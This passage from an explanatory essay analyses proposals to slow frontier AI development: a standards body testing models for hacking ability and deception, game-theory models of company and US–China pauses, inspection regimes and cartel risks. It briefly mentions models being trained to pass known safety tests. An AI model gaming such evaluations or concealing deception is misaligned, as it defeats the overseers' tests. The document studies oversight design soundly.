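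The new body would set tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs of deception. Companies would at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary".

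Hassabis doesn't say what would make a slowdown necessary. A review in the last month before release wouldn't show whether a company was secretly training a stronger model, so the standards body could not enforce a slowdown without evaluators like those Amodei wants. The two proposals fit together fairly well, since the evaluators would observe the companies and the standards body would decide the limit.

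Hassabis's plan drew unusually broad support. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering such a body. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have it running by the end of the year.

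### When would two companies keep to a slower pace?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, but the companies can move faster. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

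Suppose racing adds 12% a year to a company's profits and takes 8% a year from its rival's. If both race, each company's profits grow by 4% a year. If safety advances at half the companies' full speed, they must give up half of that growth, or 2 percentage points a year, to keep pace with it. For simplicity, suppose also that the danger is the same however far the companies get ahead of safety.

If that danger is below 2% a year, both companies do better racing than pacing, and no agreement between them will last. Between 2% and 6%, they may both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 6%, the leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so a permanent race is no longer stable. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two cut-offs would fall to 1% and 3%.

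In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race can keep both companies to the safe pace, but only if they can see each other's progress. If a company can hide new models until release, it can build up a lead before its rival responds.

The greater the danger, the longer companies can take to notice a breakaway without the arrangement failing. In the example, with future profits discounted at 10% a year, a 2.5% annual danger would keep both companies to the slower pace even if each took 19 months to notice that the other had broken away. At 2.1%, they would have to notice within four months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay. These evaluators therefore matter most when the danger is only just high enough to justify slowing down.

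Their analysis probably understates the temptation to cheat, because it leaves out the research a company can do with an unreleased model. It also assumes that unreleased models pose no danger, which the attack on Hugging Face contradicts.

### How long could two countries stay paused?

Checking is harder between countries because a government can hide a data centre or tamper with equipment in ways a company can't. In the AI Futures Project's longer plan for an American and Chinese pause, both countries would declare their chips, inspectors would count them, and training would happen only in data centres open to audit. The project warns that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its advanced chips to convince the other that it had stopped.

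Gan's model shows how good the inspections would have to be. In it, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume capability work. In his main example, each country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats scores 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If it is caught in time, the two countries race and it scores 1.

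Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then roughly 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it. But a government that valued winning more than the example assumes might still cheat, and at that level of inspection it would succeed about two times in three.

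The agreement also gets harder to keep over time. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster and faster, and eventually the burden of inspections outweighs what the countries gain from cooperating.

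| Change to Gan's main example | How long the agreement can last |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own research | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 months |
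| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs as illustrations, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. He also assumes that merely overtaking a paused leader brings a decisive advantage, though in his simulation the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. The direction of his result is more convincing than the dates. A five-year pause, as in the AI Futures Project's plan, would need inspections that become cheaper or faster, or limits on chip supply.

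An agreement to pause would also need terms for what happens after the pause. In the simulation, a joint two-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish then removes the danger from the other's project. If the second country carries on, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

Both papers rely on the threat of a renewed race to deter cheating, but this threat may not be believable when racing is extremely dangerous. A government that catches its rival cheating might prefer to stay paused, and the rival would know that. When Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, no amount of inspection deters cheating for the first six months. The agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable and before inspections become too expensive. When he puts the chance at 28%, cooperation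 is worth so little that the agreement can last only a few days.

Ways to punish cheating without resuming the race would be valuable. A national government can fine a company or block its products. Countries have fewer options against each other, and some are frightening. The AI Futures Project's longer plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's AI chips. That might deter cheating without either side having to build a dangerous AI, but carrying out the threat could start a war.

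### What have governments agreed to?

The American government has taken a small step towards overseeing AI companies, but not towards slowing them down. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He also vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

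The United States and China are talking about AI, though they are far from an agreement to slow down. After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying restraint. Both sides could begin that work without accepting a slower pace, and an agreement would be much quicker to set up if the inspection methods already existed.

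Chinese critics have called pacing a Cold War tactic, and its supporters have given them some reason to think so. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves America's lead. The AI Futures Project says an American slowdown would be valuable partly because it would also slow China, whose companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped, so the United States could start slowing down alone and speed up again if necessary. That may reassure American officials, but it would make China less likely to see the slowdown as an invitation to cooperate.

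ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval under Hassabis's plan, since the only incentive he offers is access to the American market. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks as large as those Amodei describes need a body with wider membership, and proposes a United Nations process on verification. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries.

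Wider membership would make the rules more legitimate, but the most urgent agreement is among the few countries that can build frontier AI. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. The United States and China could reach an agreement first and admit other countries later, provided its terms did not lock in an American lead.

### Would it be a cartel?

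Suppose two companies each spend $30 billion a year on training, mainly to take customers from each other, and neither gets ahead. If both agree to spend half as much, each saves $15 billion and keeps its customers. Both would therefore have a reason to agree even if AI were perfectly safe. In Gan's example, saved development costs make up two fifths of each country's gain from cooperating. A company's support for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a slowdown is needed.

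Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Martin Wolf of the Financial Times also suspects that the companies may want a cartel, cheaper competition or weaker regulation, but he still supports slowing down. These views are compatible, because a safety rule can be necessary even when companies profit from it, as with building codes that require fire doors.

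Companies may offer to set standards in order to avoid laws, which would weaken regulation. At a G7 meeting in June, AI executives proposed sharing some oversight with governments through a common framework for standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. The same conditions make sense for Hassabis's proposed standards body. He wants independent experts and open-source representatives on its board, but most of its funding would come from the companies it judges. A compulsory levy would make it harder for a company to punish a bad result by withholding funds.

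The limit should also apply to research that makes models more capable, and leave companies free to compete on price and for customers. A cartel raises prices by restricting supply, whereas a rule that companies must use 70% of their computing power to serve customers would tend to increase supply and lower prices. A scheme that holds back finished models looks much more like a cartel, so it needs stronger public evidence of danger.

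Newcomers need protection too. Hassabis would exempt developers whose models are below the frontier, which would keep the cost of testing from shutting out small companies. But a cap on capability at today's level would stop a careful newcomer from overtaking a careless leader. A limit on risk would avoid this if the assessors are fair, because it lets whoever is safest go ahead.

Finally, a government should consult the companies, set the limit in public, and let them coordinate only on that limit. The permission should expire unless the government renews it based on published evidence, so that the companies can't keep a profitable arrangement after the danger has passed. A company that wants a cartel would object to most of these conditions, so we could learn more about a company's motives from its response to them than from its support for a slower pace.
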